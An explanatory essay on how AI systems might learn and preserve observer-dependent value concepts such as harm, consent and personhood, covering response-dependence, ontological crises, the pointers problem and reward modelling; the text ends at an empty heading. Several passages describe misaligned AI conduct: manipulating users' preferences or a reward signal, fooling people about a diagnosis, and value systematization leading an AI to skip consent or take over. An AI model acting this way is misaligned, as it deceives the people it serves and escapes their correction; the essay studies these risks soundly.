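# How an AI should treat human values whose key concepts depend on observers

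## What it means for a value concept to depend on observers

Ethics and law rest on concepts such as person, harm, consent and death, none of which has a sharp boundary in physics. A dying body goes through a series of chemical changes, and no physical law makes one of them the moment of death. People draw the line, and where they draw it depends partly on what they need it for. This has become a practical question for artificial intelligence because developers want AI systems to pursue goals that contain these words. A developer who tells a system to avoid harm is relying on a meaning that comes partly from other people, who disagree with each other and change their minds.

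Suppose a family buys a gardening robot and tells it to keep the garden free of weeds. The robot needs to know more than how to identify every plant species, because a weed is roughly a plant growing where people don't want it. Dandelions are weeds on this family's lawn but a crop on a farm that sells them for salad, so the robot has to learn about the family as well as about plants. Ten years later the children own the house, and they like dandelions. Most people would say that the dandelions are no longer weeds and that the robot should leave them alone. But suppose the parents also told the robot never to harm the dog, and the children have come to believe that kicking a dog does it no harm. Few people would want the robot to accept that. Both instructions depend on human judgment, but a change in that judgment seems to change only what the first one requires.

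### Searle's distinction

The usual starting point is a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He calls features of the world intrinsic if they exist regardless of us, and observer-relative if they are true of a thing only because of how some people treat, use or judge it. His example is an object on his desk, part wood and part metal. Its mass and chemical composition are intrinsic. It is also a screwdriver, but only because people made it to be one, or use or regard it as one. As a rough test, Searle suggests asking whether the feature could exist in a world that had never contained a conscious being.

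The test needs a correction that matters for ethics, because a feature can involve minds without being observer-relative. On Searle's account, mental states are themselves intrinsic. A pain exists only in a mind, but nobody else has to regard it as a pain for it to be one. The attitudes that make a piece of wood and metal a screwdriver are likewise intrinsic facts about the people who have them.

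Searle argues that something can be observer-relative without being a matter of opinion. He separates two senses of "objective". The ontological sense concerns how a thing exists, and in this sense mountains are objective and pains are subjective. The epistemic sense concerns judgments, and a claim is objective in this sense if its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of whoever makes or hears it. The claim that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is epistemically objective, but the claim that he was a better artist than Rubens is not. The two senses are independent. "Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is an epistemically subjective judgment about ontologically objective things, while "I have a pain in my back" reports an epistemically objective fact about something ontologically subjective.

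Being a screwdriver is ontologically subjective because it depends on users, but someone who calls a screwdriver a teaspoon is wrong. Searle makes the same point about the five-dollar bill in his pocket. It is money only because people accept it as money, but it is still a fact that it is money. An AI can therefore be wrong about an observer-relative matter and can collect evidence on it. A gardening robot that pulls up a family's roses as weeds has made an error, even though no plant is a weed in itself.

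Searle also makes the more controversial claim that every function is observer-relative. It is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, he argues, but saying that the heart is *for* pumping blood presupposes that survival is worth having. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump. The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan instead explain functions by causal history. Roughly, hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function whatever anyone values. Searle replies that colds would then have the function of spreading germs. The dispute bears on harm and death, since people often explain both as a loss of functioning.

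### The response-dependence schema

Searle's distinction doesn't tell us whose attitudes count, or whether snap reactions count as much as considered ones. Philosophers make this explicit with a schema:

x is C if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions K.

A concept that fits the schema is response-dependent. According to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. In the standard example, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to people under normal conditions. For "weed", R is wanting the plant gone, S is the people whose garden it is, and K might be that they know which plant they are looking at. A plant behind the shed that nobody has noticed can be a weed, because the schema only requires that S would want it gone under K. K also allows for mistakes. A family that digs up a rare orchid, thinking it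 a thistle, has removed something that was never a weed by the family's own standard.

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, applied the schema to value as a whole: a thing is a value just when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He listed the questions this leaves open, including who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Careless answers make the schema trivial. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the example that if S can be any imaginable being, even squareness is response-dependent, because a square is whatever a perfect squareness-detector would perceive as square. He suggests admitting only beings that actually exist. Pettit adds that K needs an independent description and can't just mean "whatever conditions make people get it right".

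People in S may also respond differently from one another. The chemical PTC tastes bitter to about 70 percent of Western Europeans, but most of the others, who carry a different gene variant, taste no bitterness, so it is unclear whether PTC is bitter. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this sort of nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Vallentyne is less worried by it. He says that an action may be neither permissible nor impermissible if only some of the relevant people disapprove of it, and that a theory can tolerate a few such cases but not a great many.

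### Rigid and flexible readings

The schema also leaves open whether S and K are fixed as they are now or refer to whoever is around later. The family's robot went wrong because of this ambiguity. Let t₀ be the time when someone gives the instruction and t any later time.

On the flexible reading, x is C at t if and only if x would produce R in the people of t under the conditions at t.

On the rigid reading, x is C at t if and only if x would produce R in the people of t₀ under the conditions at t₀.

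Let t₀ be the year the parents bought the robot and t the time ten years later. The parents wanted the dandelions gone at t₀, but at t the children don't. The dandelions are no longer weeds on the flexible reading. The rigid reading wrongly still counts them as weeds, so the robot goes on destroying flowers that everyone in the house likes. The flexible reading goes wrong about the dog. The parents, calm and well informed, would have judged that a kick harms it, and the children would not, so the flexible reading counts the kick as harmless, while the rigid reading correctly counts it as a harm.

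Philosophers mostly discuss cases like the dog. Vallentyne imagines people who come to approve of torture for fun, perhaps because something in the atmosphere has altered their characters. On a flexible account, an action is wrong if the people of its own time and place would disapprove of it, so these people's torture would be permissible. Vallentyne thinks this is crazy. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) makes the same point with slavery, which would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. Lewis denied that his own theory implies that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

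However, the rigid reading also protects whatever errors people were making at t₀. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that "right" names a fixed question. He compares a calculator that computes 2 + 3 with one that computes what it will itself output when someone presses those keys, so that any output is correct. People are like the first, he says, while an AI built simply to give people what they want is like the second, and would also have a reason to change what they want. A reader of the post asked whether a time traveller from 1800 should refuse to listen to the modern case against slavery. Although fixing today's attitudes guards against a future that accepts slavery again, fixing the attitudes of 1800 might have preserved it.

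The result then depends largely on K. If K requires that the people of 1800 be fully informed and benevolent, perhaps they would have condemned slavery too. Vallentyne allows the same repair for flexible accounts, since fewer of the later people's depraved reactions will count if those people are idealised enough. Neither repair settles how much idealising is enough. Calling an account "rigid" also leaves open which moment to fix. Vallentyne counts an account as rigid if it uses the dispositions of the *speaker's* society at the time of speaking. On that account, the parents and the children each fix the meaning of "harm" by their own society's dispositions when they give an order, so a robot that takes orders from both still has to know whose meaning to use.

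Vallentyne's main conclusion is that a rigid account isn't response-dependent. He compares it with water. People first pick out water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and water would still be H₂O if something else flowed in the rivers. Likewise, if the fixed observers disapprove of exactly those actions that fail to maximise happiness, then wrongness just is failure to maximise happiness, and the disapproval was only a way of identifying it. Pettit describes a similar view of colour, on which "red" refers to a physical property of surfaces, and human responses explain only why the word came to refer to that property. But Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, argues against collapsing response-dependent properties into their grounds, the underlying features that draw the response.

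If human responses are only evidence of harm, an AI that has worked out what they are evidence of could in principle stop asking people. But it has to keep asking if the responses of living people make something a harm.

### Four things that observer-relativity is not

A vague word has borderline cases, which competent users who know all the facts may still classify either way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall, whom people may or may not call tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists when a fertilised egg becomes a person as a question nobody can answer, because the case is borderline in an absolute way. But a word can be vague without being observer-relative. Searle treats mountains as intrinsic features of the world, yet it is unclear where a mountain stops and the valley begins. "Old enough to vote" is observer-relative,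 since it depends entirely on human arrangements, but its cutoff is exact to the day. In principle, vagueness can be removed simply by choosing one of the word's admissible readings, which are the sharp versions that fit all its clear cases.

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nothing English speakers have done so far determines whether it is still a cat. In Simon Blackburn's example, which is closer to law, "mother" was clear until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

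A more exact rule (say, 1.835 metres or more) can remove the vagueness of "tall", but Waismann thought that no rule could remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance which cases a rule will fail to cover. He found open texture even in "gold", which people don't usually think of as depending on observers. His example was a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate what a word means from what we can know, and wrongly treats open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness. Even so, such cases are a real problem for AI, since a very capable system might itself create many of the new situations that its instructions don't cover.

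Gallie (1956) introduced the idea of essential contestedness in *Essentially Contested Concepts* to describe concepts like art and democracy. He imagines a game similar to skittles with no points or judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. On his account, people use a contested concept to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders, and new circumstances can change what it consists of. People who use the concept also know that others rank the parts differently, and they defend their own ranking against the rest.

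Gallie argues that the teams are playing the same game because they all learned it from a common exemplar, an admired team or tradition whose play everyone accepts as the way to play. "Screwdriver" is observer-relative too, but nobody fights over it. People who disagree about whether a country is democratic think that they are right and the others are wrong, not that their own opinion makes the country democratic. An AI that settled the matter with a poll would therefore miss what they are arguing about.

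Treating paper as money makes it money. Many communities once treated certain women as witches, but this made none of them witches, because a witch was supposed to have magical powers, which nobody has. A response-dependent concept can also be empty, but only if nothing would draw the response. Michael Smith notes in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) that a philosopher can analyse value in terms of human dispositions and still hold that no value judgment is true.

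### Person, harm, consent and death

Person, harm, consent and death each depend on observers in a different way. The capacity to think or feel is intrinsic to whoever has it, but being a *person*, in the sense of having standing and rights, seems to be a status that people assign. Legislatures have granted it to companies and withheld it from slaves. With *harm*, the pain and torn tissue are intrinsic, but people supply the standard for judging whether someone is worse off. A surgeon and a mugger may make the same cut, but only the mugger leaves the person worse off by the measures people care about. *Consent* combines a willing state of mind, which is intrinsic on Searle's account, with conventions about which words or gestures express that willingness, who is competent to consent and how much they must know first. With *death*, the stopping of the heart and the loss of brain activity are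 intrinsic, but which loss counts as death depends on observers.

Some philosophers think that this view overstates the role of observers, above all for death and personhood. They hold that "death" and "person" name real kinds, categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone recognises them. Searle's own test supports their case, since ferns died long before any creature could regard them as dead. And people who campaigned against slavery believed that slaves were already persons and that the law had been wrong about this.

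Shapiro and Roberts describe the general view behind this position, on which a term for a natural kind picks out one of nature's "joints" and science will eventually discover exactly where that joint lies. They don't take sides on the metaphysics, but they point out that different sciences recognise different joints and that how people classify things depends on their purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The real-kinds view seems strongest for clear cases, such as a fern that has rotted away. It is weaker for borderline cases, such as a patient whose heart beats only because of a machine, and those are the cases for which people need a rule. More research could settle them if the view holds there too, but not otherwise.

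### Learning the concepts, and five ways to handle them

Few people expect to write human values out in full, so much of the work on giving AI systems good goals relies on value learning, in which an AI infers what people value instead of being given a finished goal. Developers might ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the system towards the ones they prefer, or the system might infer preferences from what people do. Either way, the evidence consists of responses from particular people under particular conditions, which in the schema's terms is a sample of R from some S under some K. Suppose a thousand people label examples of harm this year. A system could learn from them to predict what those same people would say, to predict what people in 2040 would say, or to detect whatever feature the labellers were reacting to. All three rules may fit this year's labels perfectly, and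 more labels from the same people wouldn't tell them apart. The system may also replace its ontology, the list of things and properties it uses to model the world, with one in which nothing matches its goal (an ontological crisis).

So somebody has to decide how the AI should carry the concept forward, and there are five main ways to do it:

- Developers can fix a formal definition in advance and have the AI apply it whatever people later say.
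- They can keep ordinary usage, so that the AI applies the word as competent speakers without special training apply it.
- They can have the AI defer to an institution, such as a court or a medical body, and accept its ruling on whether the concept applies.
- They can have the AI extrapolate, which means working out how people would apply the concept if they knew more and had thought longer.
- They can revise the concept on purpose, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, and give the AI the new version.

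## How a goal loses its definition when the model of the world changes

All five ways assume that the AI can still find persons, harms and deaths in its model of the world. It may lose that ability in an ontological crisis. The *Ontological Crisis* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, compares such a crisis to that of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out anew what to care about.

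### Goals that stay defined

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Even if we say the goal still has a value, that value is zero whatever the AI does, so the goal can't help it choose between actions.

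Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal based on our current understanding of the world, such as making human life as meaningful as possible. Earlier writers on AI safety had argued that an AI would protect its goals as it became more intelligent, for the same reason that most people would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. Tegmark points out that the AI would also have a reason to improve its model of the world, and that a better model may show that the old goal is meaningless.

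He concludes that only goals stated purely in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined. A complete goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but physicists don't know whether time has an end. People couldn't rank the possible arrangements either, because most of them contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has experienced such a universe. Some simpler quantities that an AI could maximise do seem to have exact definitions. They include entropy (roughly, disorder), the computing capacity of the universe, the AI's own ability to predict the future, and the share of all matter that makes up some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. On one theory, the amount of consciousness in the universe also has an exact physical definition.

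None of these goals looks desirable. Maximum entropy means a uniform universe in which nothing happens. Maximising consciousness could mean preferring ten billion people in unbearable suffering to nine billion happy ones. Tegmark also argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any exact physical problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it more fully by getting rid of us and using our atoms for something else.

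However, physical goals are less safe than Tegmark suggests. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already described an AI that learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. Physics also doesn't define exactly what counts as matter in human form.

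Goals stated in ordinary concepts may also be less likely to lose their definition than the example of souls implies. Nothing in the AI's new model corresponds to a soul, but a physicist's description of a hospital still includes the bodies, the stopped hearts and the doctors who sign death certificates. An AI looking for "death" in that description would find several candidates and need some way to choose between them.

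### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes a method for this. He first considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. An AI that maximises a reward signal has a goal of this kind. He rejects the idea because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the AI might try to manipulate it.

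His method instead translates the goal from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. Each ontology consists of a list of possible world states and a set of probability tables. For each action x, the table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A subscript shows which ontology a table belongs to, so T₀ˣ comes from the old one and A₁ from the new one.

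The goal is a utility function U, which gives each state in O₀ a number, with higher numbers for better states. It gives no number to the states in O₁. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from the new states to the old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread a new state over several old ones instead of matching it with exactly one. Let φ(i|j) be the probability that φ assigns to old state i when the agent is in new state j. The translated goal, U∘φ, applies φ first and then U:

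(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φ(i|j) U(i)

The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probability φ gives each one. If φ matches a new state to two old states, worth 10 and 0, with probability 1/2 each, the new state is worth 5.

The method then depends on choosing a good φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact. To measure this, he adds a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. He also borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, which requires that each model can simulate the other.

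Suppose the agent wants to predict what action x will do in some new state. It can read the answer from T₁ˣ. Alternatively, it can take a detour: translate the state into the old ontology with φ, apply T₀ˣ there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, both routes give about the same answer. De Blanc measures any disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

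D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p. For two whole tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences for all the states. He then chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The products run from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is the detour through the old model. The sum over T₁ˣ compares that detour with the new model's own predictions, for every action. The term with A₁ and A₀φ compares what the agent would observe in each new state with what the old model would predict there. The rest of the formula does the same in the opposite direction, with the new model simulating the old one. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the observation terms, where the table sizes don't allow it, but his description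 in words gives the terms in this form.)

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

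His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck on several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the following φ. Each column shows how φ spreads one new square over the old ones.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

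The goal of standing at the right end gives a utility of 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated goal is the bottom row, which gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to every other square. The agent walks to the right end of the real corridor, as most people would expect. This goal keeps its meaning because it is tied to an observation. In both models, the agent sees the right end only from the last square. If φ matched new square 5 with anything other than old square 4, the old model would predict the wrong observation and the sum would increase.

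Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third square. The translated goal is then the third row, so the new third square is worth 0.496 and the fourth is worth 1. The agent would go to the fourth square. That is correct if its owner wanted it next to the last square, but not if the owner wanted it third from the left, perhaps to guard a painting there. In the four-square corridor these were the same place, so the owner didn't have to say which one they meant.

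All the middle squares look the same to the agent, and only their distances from the two ends tell them apart. The new third square is two steps from both ends. No old square is, so φ splits it almost evenly between the two nearest matches. This split also leads to poor predictions. An agent that steps right from the new third square is certain to reach the fourth, but predicting the step through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only about 36 percent and the right end about 50 percent.

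De Blanc observes that an agent can translate from one ontology to the other and back and nearly recover what it started with. This is true of the end squares, but by his figures the new third square comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time, and more often as one of its neighbours.

He calls the method ad hoc, and says that it works only for a certain class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. The method also starts from an ontology that a programmer understands well enough to write a utility function for, and he points out that people may not understand an ontology that an AI has learned from experience.

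### What matching predictions leaves out

Another limitation matters more for concepts like consent. The method matches states by what they lead the agent to observe. The utility function U doesn't appear in the sum that determines φ, so the method gives no extra weight to differences that people care about.

Take an old model with only two states. In one, a patient has signed a consent form freely, and in the other, the patient has signed it because a relative made threats. A hospital robot's sensors register the same signature in both cases, and nothing the robot does turns one state into the other. The robot then adopts a new model that has just one state, "signed", and that predicts its observations equally well. Let p be the probability with which φ matches "signed" with the free signature. The only part of de Blanc's sum that depends on p is, for each action,

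log(1/p) + log(1/(1 − p))

which is smallest when p is ½. If the old goal gave 1 to a free signature and 0 to a forced one, the new goal gives ½ to every signature. The robot's predictions are as good as ever, but it no longer has any reason to care whether someone threatened the patient.

Many value concepts distinguish between things that look alike to a machine. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote may work just like a real one in every shop. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats it as an open question whether two models that predict equally well must have concepts that translate into each other, though it mentions "natural latents" as a first answer for some cases.

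Better sensors would help somewhat. If the robot could hear what people say about each signature, consent would be tied to an observation, as the right end of the corridor was. But the robot would preserve only its ability to predict what people say. A patient's family may say a signature was freely given because they never heard about the threats. In terms of the response-dependence schema, the robot would have kept the response R but lost the conditions K that make a response count.

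### Keeping the old concepts and patching them

In December 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai described an ontological crisis in a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, and some basic psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, and it returns an error when it gets particles instead, so the robot crashes.

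A map like de Blanc's might help the robot find small metal discs again. It would be less help in recognizing which discs are money. A coin doesn't change physically when a government withdraws it from circulation, but it may no longer be worth collecting.

Dai was mainly interested in people, who also have values that don't mention particles. He argues that our everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter", and treat pain as a sort of label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, but people who learn physics don't usually rewrite their values to fit it. According to Dai, they keep the old ontology with the values stated in it, and add rules of thumb that use physics where it helps. For example, a doctor can use chemistry to choose an anaesthetic without deciding which patterns of particles are pain.

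Dai considers this a clever solution but doubts that it will keep working. Future minds may be able to copy themselves or merge, and rules of thumb made for separate people don't cover such cases. Somebody would then have to translate human values properly, and he isn't sure that any principled translation exists. Evolution built our models of the world piece by piece, so there may be no single natural way to translate them into physics. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and may not accept a translation just because it gives an answer.

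A reader replied that people already have a translation, in a sense. Some process in the brain, m, turns the world into concepts, and another, v, turns those concepts into a value judgement. Together, v∘m goes from the world to the judgement, whatever the true physics turns out to be, and m becomes part of the goal. On this view, learning physics never makes the old values meaningless. It shows people in more detail how their judgements work, and they may then find flaws they want to correct.

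This has the same form as U∘φ, but m is a real process that an AI could study in living people, instead of searching for the map that best matches two sets of predictions. If people distinguish free signatures from forced ones, m would too. Dai responded by asking what process m could be, given that it must accept every possible state of the world. A human brain produces concepts only for situations it can take in, and many possible worlds have no brains in them. The process also makes mistakes. When a frightened person mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder, m has produced the concept of an intruder from a coat, so the AI needs some standard for when m is working properly.

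People could instead give up any value whose object doesn't appear in fundamental physics. Wei Dai's *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), a follow-up to the story of the robot, warns against doing this selectively. Anyone who applied the rule consistently would also have to stop caring about pain and happiness, which don't appear in fundamental physics either. Tyrrell McAllister objected in the comments that a concept needn't be fundamental as long as it reduces to physics, and that pain might pass this test while other concepts fail. Dai answered that a concept fails only if every possible reduction of it fails, and he accused Yudkowsky of having dropped a concept after ruling out a single reduction. Yudkowsky said that he had kept the value and looked for a better physical basis for it, an approach he later called rescuing the utility function.

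Another proposal in the comments is for people to build an "adaptor" from the new ontology to the old one by working out how their own brains apply the old concepts. The reader who restated the proposal this way soon saw a problem, which is that some things in the new ontology couldn't exist in the old one. For example, if someone believes that the mind is entirely separate from the body, their ontology has no place for brain damage, and studying how they apply their concepts may not reveal what they would want done about it.

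### The pointers problem

An AI that serves people faces a similar difficulty even if nobody's model of the world changes, because its model may differ from theirs. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some worlds a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but the pictures rarely show it. He ranks a world low when he does see mass graves, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, so the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

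An AI should pursue what people value rather than their impression of it, but Wentworth argues that it is hard even to say what this means. Human values are about latent variables, which are things in a model of the world that nobody observes directly. People infer happiness, and even trees, from what reaches their eyes and ears. They can also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or hear about. Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist, so the AI can't make them happy.

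The AI must then choose between the human's model of the world, which will make its predictions worse, and its own, which may not contain the things the human values. Having people rank the AI's actions instead of possible worlds doesn't help much, because they can't foresee all the effects, and some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and to define "correspond".

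Wentworth thinks the problem can be solved for at least some concepts. Trees, for example, form a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise this pattern. The argument is weaker for weeds. A robot might still find a reliable pattern, but it would have to look for it in the gardeners rather than the plants.

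*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) describes people who try to please the ghosts of their ancestors in nearly everything they do, and who give the ghosts as their reason to be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. If they learn that there are no ghosts, no ghost is left unhappy, but they lose their explanation for these other values. They might keep all the values and drop the explanation. They might keep only the values that never depended on ghosts, such as pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued anyway. Even if an AI could predict which of these they would do, it shouldn't simply act on the prediction, because they don't trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

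Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI's model contains only the separate problems, and humans can't understand depression in this way. The AI shouldn't just convince people that their depression is cured, and it shouldn't fall back on the cruder human model, since that would make it worse at helping them. Wentworth favours looking for the most faithful translation between the two models, but Demski points out that even the best translation may be poor. In that case, he would want the AI to fail gracefully instead of using it.

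He proposes that people's beliefs should determine whether the AI's model is good. A person can come to trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed more than their own, and could trust an AI in the same way. The AI's estimates have to match depression itself, as people conceive of it, because an AI that only had to match people's opinions about who is depressed could succeed by fooling them.

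This seems right for depression, where patients and psychiatrists largely agree on what a better diagnosis would be. It is less clear what to do about personhood, since people who disagree about whether a fetus is a person often also disagree about what a better judgement would be.

### Which values survive

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked how many human values would survive in a much more sophisticated model of the world. His first example is people who oppose betting. Anyone who understands uncertainty well can see every action as a kind of bet, so "not betting" no longer describes a distinct way of acting. He worries that few human values will avoid this problem. On his account, they grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which were evolution's rough substitutes for reproductive success. He argues that concepts formed this way tend to be messy, and that it is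 hard to keep caring about them once we understand them deeply. He suggests that even happiness might not make much sense given a complete understanding of minds.

Several readers disagreed. One rejected the opening example, arguing that betting means taking a high risk for a high reward while buying groceries carries little risk, and that this difference is real however much someone knows about probability. Another argued that happiness is a legitimate part of useful models of people. People have preferences about how others model them, this reader said, and an AI that decided happiness wasn't real would be ignoring those preferences.

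The most general objection was that no such change alters real values. People didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that they were made of atoms. A child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake one changes his beliefs but not his values, and the objector said the same of a believer who discovers that there is no God. Others answered that God, unlike a cake, is supposed to be what *makes* things good. They also imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that no experiences are possible in its universe. The objector accepted that such a universe would be worthless to the robot, but didn't think its values had changed.

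The same objector suggested that values might be *defined* as whatever survives a change of ontology. That definition would make the claim true, but it wouldn't help developers much, because they need to know beforehand which of an AI's goals will survive.

Values can also change without disappearing. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire misaligned goals that would lead it to take over. Suppose an AI has learned to avoid harming people and to ask for their consent, and comes to regard both as ways of satisfying preferences. It would behave as before in most situations, but it might stop asking for consent when it was confident the answer would be yes.

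People still care about each other after learning about atoms, but this is only weak evidence that an AI's values would survive a similar change in its model of the world. If Dai is right, people never had to translate their values, because they kept their old concepts and used physics alongside them. An AI would have the same protection only if it started with human concepts and kept them as it learned better ones.

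## How a trained model acquires these concepts

Today's language models start with something close to human concepts because they learn from human writing. They learn the word "harm" by predicting text, and developers then use people's ratings to adjust how they apply it. Nobody gives them a definition of harm, or a utility function over a list of world states like the one in de Blanc's corridor.

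### From text to ratings

In the first stage, a model learns from a huge amount of text to predict how an incomplete passage continues. Suppose the passage is a court report about a patient who signed a form after a relative threatened her. A model that keeps track of the threat will better predict whether the judge finds that she consented. But training rewards the model only for predicting what people write about consent, and some of them use the word loosely or would disagree with the judge.

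This kind of training can produce categories that nobody labelled. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that early text models such as BERT had a category closely connected to whether a name refers to a person. That category is still far from the moral concept of a person, because distinguishing a person's name, like "Maria", from a city's, like "Madrid", doesn't settle whether a fetus has rights.

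In the second stage, developers usually write a policy on what the model shouldn't produce, and people or other models rate its answers. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, explain that developers use such ratings as training data, as reward signals and as tests. Often a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that

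P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88 percent chance. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

The formula has no term for who the rater was. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 this way and admitted that they had aligned it to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

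### Testing whether the concepts match

The simplest test of whether a model has learned a concept is to hold back some of the ratings from training and see whether the model predicts them. But a model can pass this test without learning the concept. If every harmful example mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, a model that only detects weapons will predict every rating correctly.

A better test is to edit the examples, as Oesterling and colleagues did to check their models of individual raters. They recorded which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contained, and fitted a simple rule to predict one rater's verdicts from those concepts. They then had GPT-4o make a small edit that, according to the rule, should change the verdict, and checked whether the rater's verdict changed too. It usually did, although the raters in this experiment were language models. Sometimes GPT-4o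 only added a note calling the description fictional. A rater who changes a verdict because of such a note is not responding to how dangerous the text is.

The same method would work for consent. A tester could take a story in which a patient agrees to an operation and add a threat, changing nothing else. A model that has the human concept should change its answer about whether the patient consented, but not if the edit only changes the colour of the ink on the consent form. This test works only where people already know the right answer, so it can't show how the model will extend the concept to unfamiliar cases.

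*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.875 before the models reached a decision but only 0.274 afterwards. Two models might therefore represent a case in much the same way and still process it differently. The apparent similarity also depends heavily on how researchers measure it, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out.

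### When translation is guaranteed

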